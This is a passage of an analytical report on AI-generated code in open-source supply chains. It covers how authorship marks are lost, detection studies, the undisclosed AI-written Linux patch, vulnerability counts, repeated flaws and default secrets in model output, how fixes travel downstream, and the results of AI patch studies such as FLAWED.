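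A mark can also disappear at the merge. Many projects *squash* a pull request, which combines its commits into one with a new message, and the old credit lines can get lost. Other marks were never in the commits. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, recognised the work of OpenAI's Codex by branch names beginning with "codex/". Branch names are temporary labels that a squashed commit doesn't keep. Khosravani and Mockus cite another team's count of 814,522 pull requests by Codex up to July 2025. Their own search of commits, which ran to that October, found 843. They attribute the gap to squashing.

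When a maintainer publishes a release, the registry receives the files that users need, a version number and usually a link to the project, but normally not the commit history.

A company can list what its program contains in a *software bill of materials*. The list for the pharmacy's app would include the date library, version 2.4.1, its licence and perhaps a digital fingerprint of the file. This helps the company find out quickly whether it uses a version with a known flaw, but it doesn't record how anyone wrote the code. (One common format, CycloneDX, has optional fields for a component's commits. The tools that generate these lists mostly work from package names and versions, so they usually leave such fields empty.)

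*Signed build provenance* is a statement from the service that built a package, certifying that the file came from a particular commit in a particular repository. This makes it harder for an attacker to swap in a different file unnoticed. The build service cannot detect whether a person or a model wrote the code, but the statement lets users reliably trace the file to that commit, which may still include a credit line.

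| Step | What the record contains | Evidence of AI authorship |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | Author's name, message, optional credit line | Absent if the tool adds none or the developer removes it |
| Merge | The original commits, or one squashed commit | Can disappear when the project squashes |
| Publication | Files, version number, usually a link to the project | Stays behind in the repository |
| Bill of materials | Names and versions of components | Normally none |
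| Signed build provenance | Repository, commit and build service | None directly, but it identifies the commit |

Downstream users therefore can't see whether AI wrote the code once it is published, but they can often find out if the mark of AI authorship reached the main code. If the mark was missing from the commit or lost in the merge, no later step can restore it. Someone at the pharmacy could trace version 2.4.1 back to Ohio and find only the maintainer's name, because she committed the model's function herself.

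### Recognising AI code without a mark

Horikawa and colleagues tested whether software can recognise an agent's commits from their content. They took 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established projects, hid the marks that identify agents, and trained detectors to tell agents' commits from people's. Given one random commit of each kind, the best detector ranked the agent's higher 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Most of this success came from the length of the commit message and the size of the change. In a typical project, the median message was 73 words long for Claude Code and 10 for people. When detectors saw only the changed code, the figure fell from 86% to 72%.

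These results are much less useful in practice, because only 5.9% of the commits came from agents. Suppose a detector finds 60% of agents' commits and wrongly flags 7.5% of human ones (both rates are invented). Out of 1,000 commits, it flags 35 of the 59 by agents and 71 of the 941 by people, so about two in three flags are wrong. The real detectors did no better, with at most 33% of their flags correct. Some of the flags counted as wrong may have been on unmarked AI commits, which the researchers had to treat as human. Even so, this evidence is too weak to justify accusing a contributor.

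The maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request that added 8,770 lines, judging it probably AI-generated. The contributor said AI had only done autocompletion. The commits had no marks of AI use, and the public evidence doesn't settle who was right.

### The Linux patch whose reviewer wasn't told

In June 2025, the Linux developer Sasha Levin told a conference that a language model had written an entire patch merged under his name in Linux 6.15, including its description. *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) reported the talk on LWN, a news site that covers Linux kernel development. Levin had reviewed and tested the patch, but the maintainer who accepted it first learned from the article that a model had written it.

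The patch replaced a hand-built lookup table with the kernel's standard kind and dropped the `__read_mostly` hint. This hint places the table in memory alongside other data that rarely changes, which can make the kernel slightly faster. A reader pointed out the omission in the comments on the day the article appeared. The kernel has a version of the standard table that keeps the hint, but the model didn't use it.

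This slip probably harmed nobody, and one commenter thought that dropping the hint might even help. The maintainer wrote that he missed it because Levin would not have removed the hint lightly without mentioning it, so he had trusted the patch more than he would have trusted a tool's output. Reviewers save a lot of effort by relying on what they know about an author's habits, but in this case that knowledge misled the maintainer.

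The maintainer also wrote that he would have caught the slip if he had known a model wrote the patch, which is hard to verify. Levin did know, and had written the kernel's standard table himself, yet he missed the slip too. Disclosure would have given the maintainer a reason to look harder, but he might still have missed it.

Levin objected that developers had submitted patches generated by older tools for more than a decade. The maintainer replied that those patches normally name the tool in their descriptions. A wider argument followed about what to record. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) reports several proposals, including "Generated-by", "Co-developed-by" and "Assisted-by". Jakub Kicinski thought the information mattered only during review, and that a permanent line was free advertising for the tool. Kees Cook came to favour a permanent line because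 someone might later need to find every patch that a particular tool had produced. Cook's argument is stronger for people downstream, who run the code long after review ends.

Under the kernel's documented rules, contributors should now add an "Assisted-by" line that names the AI tool and the model version, and AI agents must not add "Signed-off-by", the line in which a person certifies the right to contribute the code. The disclosure rule depends on contributors being honest. Mark Brown warned during the debate that some people would use the tools without disclosing it whatever the policy, and detectors that are wrong two times out of three won't catch them.

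### How the Vibe Security Radar traces a flaw

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* works backwards from security flaws that people have already found. (SSLab is a university security lab, and "vibe coding" means building software by prompting a model, often without reading the result.) According to the project's description of its method, Vibe Security Radar traces each flaw roughly as follows:

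1. It collects public advisories, which are notices about vulnerabilities, from several databases. Many of them have CVE numbers.
2. It finds the commit that fixed the flaw, using links in the advisory or a search on GitHub.
3. It runs `git blame`, a command that identifies which commit last changed each line, to find the commits that may have introduced the flaw.
4. It searches those commits for the marks of 40 AI tools, such as credit lines and bots' email addresses.
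5. A language model studies the fix to work out what was wrong, then judges whether each marked commit caused it. This should remove commits that merely touched the same file.

The third step often causes trouble. *Between the Commits* (2026) notes that this way of tracing bugs is known to sometimes identify the wrong commit, such as one that only reformatted the code. It also works poorly when a fix only adds lines, because there is no old line to trace, so it is poorly suited to omissions like the missing check in Cloudflare's library. According to the project, its last step can also go wrong, especially in borderline cases.

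The radar found 6 flaws in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. About 18 more from 2025 brought the total to 74, of which Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* lists 14 as critical and 25 as high-severity. ThreatCluster's *AI Code Tools Linked to Increased Vulnerabilities in Software* reports that the 74 came from 43,849 advisories and that 27 of the 35 March flaws involved Claude Code. *VibeGuard* (2026) dates the total to 20 March, so the March figure covers only about three weeks. The radar's latest count, with coverage up to 24 March, is 78 flaws among 46,831 advisories.

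### What the radar's numbers mean

The 74 vulnerabilities in the latest count are 0.17% of the radar's 43,849 advisories. But the method needs a fix to start from, and the radar has one for only 24% of the advisories. The 74 are about 0.7% of that group. Even this isn't the AI-written share, because the count misses any flaw from an unmarked commit. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, makes the same point in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. He calls the 74 a lower bound and doesn't claim that people wrote the rest.

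Claude Code's lead is partly due to the signature it adds to its work. Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that it "always leaves a signature", while Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. Users can, however, switch Claude Code's signature off. Claude Code made 83% of the marked commits by the five agents that Horikawa and colleagues studied, and it was involved in 77% of the radar's cases for March. This comparison is rough, because the two samples cover different projects and periods and the first leaves out Codex, but it gives no reason to think that Claude Code's commits are more dangerous than those of other agents.

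The rise from 6 to 35 has a similar explanation, at least in part. Khosravani and Mockus found that in projects with at least one AI-marked commit, the share of such commits rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. The number of flaws grew somewhat faster, but people usually discover flaws some time after the code goes in, so the monthly figures aren't directly comparable. A single project can also affect the total. About 20 of the 74 cases come from OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, as do five of the ten most recent entries on the radar's front page.

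OpenClaw is also the main basis for Zhao's estimate that the true number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases. The project has over 300 advisories and relies heavily on AI, but its developers have removed most of the marks, so the radar can confirm only about 20. If AI caused all 300, the radar would be missing 14 out of every 15 cases there. Nobody has shown that AI caused them all, and a project with such heavy AI use and so few marks is a poor basis for estimating open source in general. "Five to ten times" is therefore an educated guess, though the true total is almost certainly above 78.

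The lab plans to train models that recognise AI code by its style. Tests by Horikawa and colleagues suggest this may be difficult, especially when the code comes from an unfamiliar tool. One detector they tested, trained without any of Claude Code's commits, scored 52% on them, barely better than guessing.

Even a perfect count of AI-caused flaws would not include the flaws people introduce when they write the same amount of code. The count of rsync's bugs could be compared with some earlier releases, but the radar has no human baseline. A fair comparison would also have to allow for the age of the code, as with Bun's old and new bugs.

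### Comparing defects by authorship

Several studies compare AI-written with human-written changes, using fixes and reverts as signs of defects. Khosravani and Mockus compared commits within the same projects. Developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human ones. The difference was larger for the coding tool Aider, at 0.17% against 0.90% for human commits. But developers reverted OpenHands commits more often than human ones, at 1.38% against 1.03%.

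They also looked at which commit had last touched a file before a person fixed a bug in it. If agents made 30% of a project's commits and their code needed repair as often as anyone else's, agents should also have made about 30% of those earlier commits. Claude Code's share was only a third of the expected figure, and the shares for the other two tools were also well below what was expected.

The measure behind this apparently very favourable result for AI counts only repairs by humans, so it leaves out any of Claude's mistakes that developers ask Claude to correct. Claude Code makes many repairs, and 55% of its commit messages contain bug-fix words, compared with 42% of human ones. Khosravani and Mockus call this result their weakest evidence, but their reason is that between 15 and 46% of the later commits were missing from their data.

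Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests written by AI agents with the same number written by humans in popular Python projects, using data up to November 2025. The agents' changes led to bugs about as often as the human ones or less often, and most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

In a study of a business-software company, He and colleagues looked for follow-up repairs. Within a week of an AI-labelled pull request, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix than after other pull requests. The increase for new-feature pull requests was 0.3 points smaller, a difference well within chance. Developers who used AI seem to have been doing more work overall, though He and colleagues couldn't check whether a later fix concerned the same code.

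Other results are less favourable. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that commits with AI-written code were slightly more likely to need follow-up fixes, and that the code took longer to stabilise. It also found that these commits were smaller than human ones, whereas *Agentic Much?* (2026) found AI-assisted commits to be larger. The two studies probably captured different uses of AI, so their defect rates may not be comparable. *VibeGuard* cites CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, as reporting that AI-generated code has 1.7 times as many problems as human-written code.

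*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) has the largest count of problems. The researchers ran automatic code checkers on projects before and after each of 302,600 AI-marked commits to separate new problems from old ones. Depending on the AI tool, between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits introduced at least one problem, and 22.7% of the problems tracked were still there in the latest version. Almost nine in ten of the problems were "code smells", code that works but is awkward to maintain, but some were real faults. In one of Intel's projects, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined, and the program failed until a maintainer repaired it three weeks later. The counts cover only AI-marked commits, so we can't tell from them whether people would have done better.

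On this evidence, merged code marked as AI-written doesn't need repair or reversal much more often than human code. The comparisons concern ordinary bugs, and none establishes whether the same holds for security flaws. They also treat every change alike, whether it went into an unused side project or a library with a million users.

Unmarked AI code distorts the comparisons as well, because researchers have to put it in the human group. Suppose that 2% of human changes and 4% of AI changes cause a bug, and that 30% of the supposedly human changes are really AI-written. The human group's rate then comes out at

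0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 4% = 2.6%

and AI code looks about one and a half times as risky when it is really twice as risky. If unmarked AI code is about as good as marked AI code, this mixing can hide a difference but can't reverse it. So the lower revert rates for Claude Code and Aider need another explanation. Their code may simply be good, or developers may give them easier jobs, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues did find that people mostly use agents for repetitive, well-structured tasks.

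## How the same mistake appears in programs that share no library

Tracing a defect to the commit that introduced it helps everyone downstream, provided they all got the code from the same project. AI models can also spread a mistake without any shared project. Suppose a programmer at a ferry company in Dublin and another at a vet's practice in Melbourne both need to read dates written with slashes. Neither has heard of the date library in Ohio. Both ask the model that the Ohio maintainer used, get much the same forty lines, test them and merge them. Their two programs and the Ohio library now all read 03/04 as 4 March.

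If the maintainer in Ohio corrects her library, the correction can reach the pharmacy but not the programs in Dublin or Melbourne. No registry lists their copies. The copies may also differ in wording, so a search for her exact code could miss them.

### Many approvals of nearly the same code

Here every project gives its own merge approval, much like the 1,000 people in the earlier example who each checked an answer for themselves. But the projects' reviewers read nearly the same code, with the same case missing, so they will probably overlook some of the same things. Suppose each of N reviewers misses a flaw with probability m, and the misses of any two reviewers have a correlation of ρ. The share of projects that merge the flaw then has a standard deviation of

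√( m(1 − m) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N) )

With the earlier example's numbers, a ρ of 0.2 leaves the average at 300 projects but raises the typical variation from about 14 to about 205, so some flaws get into far more than 300 projects. More projects would barely reduce this variation, because N affects only the second term. (The value of 0.2 is invented. The studies below measure how alike the code is, and none of them tests whether reviewers miss the same flaws.)

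Separate copies also make discovery less useful, because a programmer who finds the flaw in one project has no reason to suspect that others have it too. If 1,000 projects share a library and each has a 1% chance per month of noticing the flaw, somebody will almost certainly notice it within a month and can report it to the maintainer, who can fix it for everyone. If each project has its own copy and the same chance of noticing, about ten fix theirs in the first month, and about 547 still have the flaw after five years.

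The company that makes the model is somewhat like an upstream maintainer, because it can train the model to give better answers. That changes the code people merge in future but does not fix existing copies of the mistake.

### Copying from Stack Overflow

Before language models, programmers spread mistakes this way by copying code from Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. For *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues collected 4,019 security-related pieces of Android code from the site. A classifier trained on hand-labelled examples marked 1,161 of them as insecure. The researchers then searched for matching code in 1.3 million free apps downloaded from Google Play between October 2015 and May 2016.

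Security-related code from the site appeared in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet. The most common insecure snippet appeared in 180,388 apps. It turned off the check that an app is connected to the right server, so an attacker on the network could intercept the connection. All the other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941 apps.

Readers had posted warnings under that piece of code, but it spread anyway. In general, insecure code with warnings turned up in more apps than insecure code without them, probably because people copy popular code more and also comment on it more. Fischer and colleagues couldn't prove that each copy came from the site. Far more apps matched code in questions than in answers, and people often post their own code when they ask a question, so some of the matching code may have been copied from the apps to the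 site.

Stack Overflow answers appear on public pages where readers can warn others about mistakes. A model answers each person separately, so if one person finds a mistake, the next one to ask won't see the correction.

### Outdated components

Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, turned Stack Overflow questions into 439,138 prompts and gave them to four models. Of the software versions they checked for known vulnerabilities, 4.6 to 7.0% had them, depending on the model. Between 2.6 and 4.7% of the recommended packages were deprecated, meaning their owners no longer maintained them. The four models, which include GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Llama 3.1, are now old. Still, models from two families had similar rates, and Li and Gao suspect outdated training data is the cause.

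Newer work shows that models often choose the same library versions. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to solve 1,000 Python tasks and state which library versions to use. Of the tasks for which a model named versions, 37 to 56% included one with a known CVE, and all ten models converged on the same few risky releases. In most cases, the CVE was public before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. The versions typically lagged the cutoff by 9 to 31 months, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a bias in the training data. Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but giving them an external list of versions helped substantially.

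These percentages are much higher than those from 2025, partly because Wang and colleagues counted a task as vulnerable if any library version chosen for it was, while Li and Gao checked only 64 popular JavaScript libraries. Developers would also have to change many of the risky versions before merging the code. When the researchers ran the generated programs' tests, only 6 to 49% passed, largely because the chosen versions failed to install or didn't work with the code.

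An outdated component is also the easiest of these repeated mistakes to find, because a scanner can look up its name and version, which it can't do for a flaw in code the model wrote itself.

### Flaws in the models' own code

Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, write 1,050 programs for *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026). They ran two security scanners on the programs and calculated how often the same kind of flaw recurred with the same feature, such as a login page or a file upload.

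| Where the flaw came back | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Other programs with the same feature | 31% | 51% |
| The same task in different words | 12% | 36% |
| The same type of application | 28% | 46% |
| A different type of application | 42% | 59% |

For account registration, four of the six models scored 100% on the first measure. A list of one model's typical flaws covered about three quarters as many flaws in another model's programs as in the first model's own. When the researchers checked a sample of the scanners' findings by hand, they judged 82% of one scanner's findings and 74% of the other's to be genuine.

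Two smaller pieces of evidence, both weak, also suggest that models from different companies make similar mistakes. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) gave three assistants the same three tasks and found that 9 of 17 types of weakness appeared in the code of all three. But Claude Code reviewed the nine scripts with instructions to list at most five problems in each, and it listed the maximum of 45. The overlap may partly reflect what that one reviewer tends to list first. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025), the lists of each tested model's ten most common vulnerability types contain only 11 distinct types between them. However, the models are old, and a test set built around particular weaknesses will tend to produce the same ones in every model.

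None of these comparisons includes people doing the same tasks. Human programmers also forget to limit login attempts, and some tasks make a particular mistake likely no matter who writes the code.

### Repeated keys and passwords

People are less likely to explain the repeated secrets that Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025) describes. A web application often signs a visitor's login token with a secret key, so that it can recognise the token later. Anyone who knows the key can forge a token, even an administrator's. Invicti, which sells security scanners, generated 20,656 applications with various models and found the text "supersecretkey" in 1,182 of them, or about 6%. Each model also had its own favourites. (Invicti's researcher was surprised, on the other hand, by how rarely the newer models made some classic mistakes, such as letting visitors slip commands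 into a database query.)

A careful reviewer would probably recognise "supersecretkey" as a placeholder. Random-looking passwords are harder to catch because, as Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation* points out, they look strong to an untrained eye. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked passwords, asked 40 models for 200 passwords each. Only 35% of those from Claude Opus 4.6 were distinct, and the fragment "#kL9" appeared in passwords from four companies' models. A reviewer who sees one such password can't tell that it is common without comparing many projects, which no project's reviewer has a reason to do.

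Model-generated passwords don't seem to be a large problem yet. GitGuardian checked 34 million passwords that appeared on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026 and classed about 28,000, or 0.08%, as model-generated. The company used strict criteria, so it may have missed some, but it concluded that the issue is not widespread.

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, examined 200 publicly running web applications that Claude Code or the app-building service Lovable had written almost entirely. They traced the vulnerabilities to eight recurring failure modes, and most of the risk came from a few areas, such as checking who may see which data. They also cite CVE-2025-48757, which covers Lovable-generated sites whose database access rules were so weak that strangers could read users' data without logging in. A CVE rarely covers a mistake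 in many separately owned programs, but this one does because the programs all came from one service. Even if Lovable generates better rules from now on, somebody still has to correct the rules in each existing database.

### Replacing a library with local code

Some researchers want projects to share less code. Singla and Davis (2026) propose that an agent write only the part of a library that a program uses, and that the program's owners keep this code as their own. The replacement has to behave like the library only in the ways the program uses it.

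The experiment covered nine JavaScript and TypeScript packages, each in 20 public projects. An agent based on Claude Opus found every place where the project used the package, wrote a replacement, removed the package, and kept revising until the project's checks passed or the agent gave up. Of the 64,634 checks that had passed before, 64,477 (99.8%) still passed. In 166 of the 180 cases, every check passed. The replacements offered 93% fewer functions and other features to the rest of the program than the original packages.

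The agent could see the checks while it worked, so the 99.8% is evidence that it could satisfy them but little evidence about behaviour they don't cover. The 14 failures involved details such as how lodash copies nested data. At a 92% success rate per package, the chance that ten replacements all pass every check is about 45% if the failures are independent.

The main benefit is that a bad upstream release can no longer reach the program. With local code, the LiteLLM attack would have had no new release to travel in. The pharmacy might also have gained something else, because its programmers know that their customers are British and could have tested the function on 03/04. (They would have had to think of it, though, and the model's first answer might well have been American.)

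Singla and Davis acknowledge that a local replacement doesn't receive the library's later security fixes. Its owners have to watch the original project, work out whether each fix matters to their copy, and make the change themselves. They also lose the testing that comes from thousands of other users. Those users' bug reports and examples are much of what makes a library easy to imitate, so if most of them left, there would be fewer reports to learn from.

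The proposal reduces the damage from shared mistakes only if the replacements contain different mistakes. If 10,000 companies ask the same model to replace the same library, they could end up with 10,000 copies of one flaw and no maintainer to report it to. Singla and Davis had one agent write 20 replacements for each package but don't report how similar the replacements were. They recommend the method for small, stable, well-tested uses and advise caution with security-sensitive code. That caution seems right, since a missed fix does the most harm in such code.

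### When merged code becomes training data

Model developers train on large collections of public code, so a mistake that many people merge today can become an example for a later model. That model may then repeat the mistake more often, which would put more copies into merged code and into the next collection. Invicti attributes the repeated secrets to training data, and Wang and colleagues attribute the outdated versions to it too, so either problem could grow this way.

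Whether it does depends on how faithfully models copy a flaw. Suppose a share h of human-written examples contain it, AI wrote a share a of the training data, and a model produces the flaw k times as often as it appears in its training data. Over many generations, provided a × k is below 1, the share of flawed examples settles at

(1 − a) × h / (1 − a × k)

If h is 10% and k is 1, the share stays at 10% however much code AI writes. If k is 1.2, the share settles at 12.5% when AI wrote half of the data and at 50% when AI wrote four fifths. If k is 0.8 and AI wrote four fifths of the data, the share falls to about 5.6%. A small tendency to exaggerate a flaw therefore has a much larger effect once AI has written most of the training data.

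Review before merging lowers k only for the flaws that reviewers catch, since those never reach the public code. The loop would therefore favour flaws that nearly every reviewer misses. Model developers can't simply leave AI-written code out of the training data, because much of it isn't labelled.

None of the studies above measured k by training a model on merged AI code. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security problems in AI coding tools, includes the closest experiment, which put one piece of insecure code in the prompt and checked whether models copied the flaw. Across six models, vulnerabilities increased by only 1.0 to 5.5%, which could be chance. That is mildly reassuring about agents that work in flawed projects, but one example in a prompt is very different from thousands in the training data. A direct test would train two models on data that differs only in whether it includes merged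 AI code, then compare the flaws in the code they write.

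## How fixes travel downstream, including fixes written by AI

Corrections travel through the same channels as mistakes. If the maintainer in Ohio learns that her function mishandles British dates and publishes a fix in version 2.4.2, it will reach the pharmacy through the same version ranges, lockfile refreshes and app updates that brought the faulty version. A lockfile or release cooldown that delayed the mistake can delay the correction just as long.

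### Adding up the delay

For any one program, the time between the release of a flaw and its removal is

delay = discovery + repair + waiting for packages in between + installation

Discovery lasts until somebody notices the flaw and reports it. Repair covers writing, reviewing, merging and publishing the fix. How long the fix then takes to reach the program depends on how the packages between the library and the program specify their dependencies.

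Suppose a dentist's website depends on the date library through three packages: a booking kit, which uses a form builder, which uses the calendar widget. Suppose also that 300 days pass before anyone reports the flaw, and the maintainer publishes a fix 14 days later. Once a fix is available to them, the website's programmers take 10 days to update their lockfile and deploy.

If all three packages accept a range of versions, their maintainers don't have to do anything, because the package manager picks version 2.4.2 of the date library at the next refresh. If each package instead requires one exact version, the widget's author has to change that requirement, test the widget and publish a new release. The form builder's maintainer has to wait for that release before doing the same, and the booking kit's maintainer has to wait for the form builder's.

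| Days spent on | Version ranges | Exact versions |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 300 | 300 |
| Repair and release | 14 | 14 |
| New release of the calendar widget | 0 | 10 |
| New release of the form builder | 0 | 30 |
| New release of the booking kit | 0 | 60 |
| The website's refresh and deployment | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 324 | 424 |

The fix reaches the website 10 days after its release in one case and 110 days after in the other. An exact version requirement delays a fix only when the package it names has to publish a new version. If the widget accepts a range and only the form builder and the booking kit require exact versions, the delay is still 10 days, because the widget release they already use accepts 2.4.2.

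A maintainer in the middle of the chain may also have abandoned their package. If each of the three packages has a 10% chance of being abandoned, and each requires an exact version of the next, the fix has a 27% chance of never getting through. The website's programmers can get around this by making their own program use the newer date library, which npm allows, but then they have to test for themselves whether the widget works with it.

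A model that cut repair time from 14 days to one would save only 13 days in either column, while halving the discovery time would save 150. AI tools that find old flaws could therefore help downstream users more than tools that write patches quickly, as long as someone has time to deal with the flaws they find.

### Measured delays

Real figures also suggest that discovery takes longest. An annual report by GitHub, from when the site had 56 million developers, found that flaws in open-source software could go unnoticed for up to four years. Once someone had identified a flaw, a fix typically came out in 4.4 weeks, according to ITPro's *GitHub*. These numbers predate coding agents, but old flaws still turn up. Java4Shell, which became public in November 2026, affects Java versions from 17.0.6 onward, and 17.0.6 was released in January 2023.

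The Java case also shows that a fast fix can achieve little by itself. The research firm Calif disclosed the flaw early, on 17 November, because details had leaked, and Oracle and the OpenJDK project published fixes that afternoon. But the flaw is in the Java runtime, the program that runs Java code, and companies keep copies of the runtime inside *container images*, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that dependency scanners miss the flaw because it isn't in a library, and that someone has to replace the runtime in every image. Until then, administrators can switch off the faulty code with a setting.

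Many downstream programs stay on a vulnerable version long after a fix exists. Liu and colleagues found that even the flaws that upstream releases did clear from npm's dependency trees took about a year to disappear. GitHub's early data on its security alerts, from December 2017 onwards, showed that users resolved about 30% within a week, according to ITPro's *GitHub discovers 4 million vulnerabilities in public code libraries*. Most of the unaddressed alerts were in projects with no contributions in the previous 90 days.

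CleanStart, which sells verified software components, reported in November 2026 that about 95% of downloads of vulnerable components happened when a fixed version was already available. That figure includes repeat downloads, so it doesn't measure the share of programs at risk. CleanStart also cites audits of 947 commercial codebases in which 41% of the components were ten or more versions behind.

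Some downstream teams don't know they need a fix. Many warning systems rely on CVE numbers, and *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (2025) found that dependent projects don't get prompt notice when these numbers are missing or late. A fix without a CVE number, such as the one for the pharmacy's wrong date, arrives only through an ordinary update.

People in the middle can also speed up a fix. In October 2026, two critical flaws in PHP, a language that runs much of the web, led Japan's Finance Ministry, the Port of Rotterdam and the Wikimedia Foundation to take services offline as a precaution. Ondřej Surý, who packages PHP for the Linux distributions Debian and Ubuntu, also supplied patched copies of old versions that no longer get official security updates. He told The Indian Express (*Who keeps the internet running*) that the release had to come a day early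 because details had leaked and people had begun using AI to search for the flaws. Attackers can also get hints from a published fix by comparing the old code with the new, so each day of delay after the release is probably more dangerous than a day before anyone knew about the flaw.

AI can also help repair a mistake that unrelated programs share. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) describes a search of GitHub projects for one insecure pattern that lets attackers read files outside the folder they should be limited to. The researchers' program found 1,756 vulnerable projects, tested the attack on each, had GPT-4 write a patch and reported the problem to the maintainers. AI makes it practical to write that many patches, but a maintainer still has to approve each one before it is merged.

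### From thousands of findings to 14 released fixes

Google DeepMind says CodeMender, its AI agent for finding and repairing security flaws, contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025. Google's researchers reviewed the patches before sending them. The count doesn't measure how well the fixes held up.

On 17 November 2026, Microsoft and GitHub described a newer experiment in which thousands of raw AI findings became 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, 2026). According to *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, a Microsoft model scanned the code of AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty, and GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed by hand that each problem was real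 and worked out a concrete solution, which took about two days per project.

By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 problems, but only 14 of those fixes were in an official release, so users who rely on releases were still waiting for the other 41. It is unclear how many of the 55 fixes contain AI-written code, because people worked on the proposed solutions and maintainers can write their own instead. The result is better evidence that careful checking gets problems fixed than that models write good patches.

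A Netty maintainer said that finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck, and that the hard part is fixing them in the limited time that maintainers have. An ImageMagick maintainer used to need 30 minutes to an hour just to understand a security report. GitHub's Security Lab uses similar methods in its own audits. Its researcher Peter Stöckli told Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026) that a person validates every report, includes a working demonstration and helps to test the fix, and that this contributes to a fix rate of 95%. (The lab calculated that rate itself.)

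Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers access to its most capable models, has led to far fewer fixes per finding. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck analysed Anthropic's public figures of 2 November 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). Of some 38,000 candidate flaws, 5,276 were confirmed and unique in the public ledger. Anthropic had reported about 5,080 of these to maintainers, and 217 (about 4%) had a public fix.

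The models alone don't explain the gap between 4% and the pilot's 56%, because Microsoft and GitHub concentrated on six projects and counted fixes that hadn't been released yet, while Anthropic reported thousands of flaws, many of them recently. Still, the figures fit the Netty maintainer's complaint. Anthropic wrote in *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of the 29,000 candidates it had at the time, and that human validation was holding it back. Gooding (2026) reports in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* that Anthropic's new scanner sends reports with proposed fixes to projects that sign up.

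Some of that validation now falls to maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. By early November he had analysed 34 and judged that 19 of them weren't vulnerabilities. Rejecting a fix for a problem that doesn't exist still takes time, and merging it would change working code for no benefit.

### How often AI-written patches fail

The most detailed test of AI-written security patches is FLAWED ("Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects"), which Keith Hoodlet, Axel Mierczuk and Spencer Michaels ran at the password manager company 1Password. They chose six serious open-source vulnerabilities, including ones in Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim, whose complete fixes needed changes in several places. Hoodlet said in the podcast episode *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) that all six were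 less than two months old when the team picked them, so the models were unlikely to have seen the solutions in training.

The two models, ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each made 540 attempts to patch each vulnerability, 20 for every combination of three working environments and nine prompts. Some prompts deliberately included wrong information about the cause or the right kind of fix. The team excluded 400 of the 6,480 patches because the model seemed to have looked up the real fix. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the main results for the other 6,080, and TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* breaks down the failures.

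| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed unrelated behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left at least one way to exploit the flaw | 49.3% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Left the flaw and added a new one | 2.2% |

The team had expected a clean fix in more than 67% of cases. Over a third of the patches in the top two rows were also fragile, because they blocked the route to the dangerous code without making that code safe. In Spring AI, a Java toolkit, attackers could make the software evaluate their own text as a command. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the text, which may stop the known attack but not a differently worded one. A robust patch would have replaced the evaluator with a restricted version.

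1Password sells security products and used the study to launch a research lab, so it had an interest in a striking result. It also published all the patches and the software for grading them, which let critics check the work. The most hostile critique, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), is a polemic, but it makes several serious technical points drawn from the paper itself. The two models' grades for the patches matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time.

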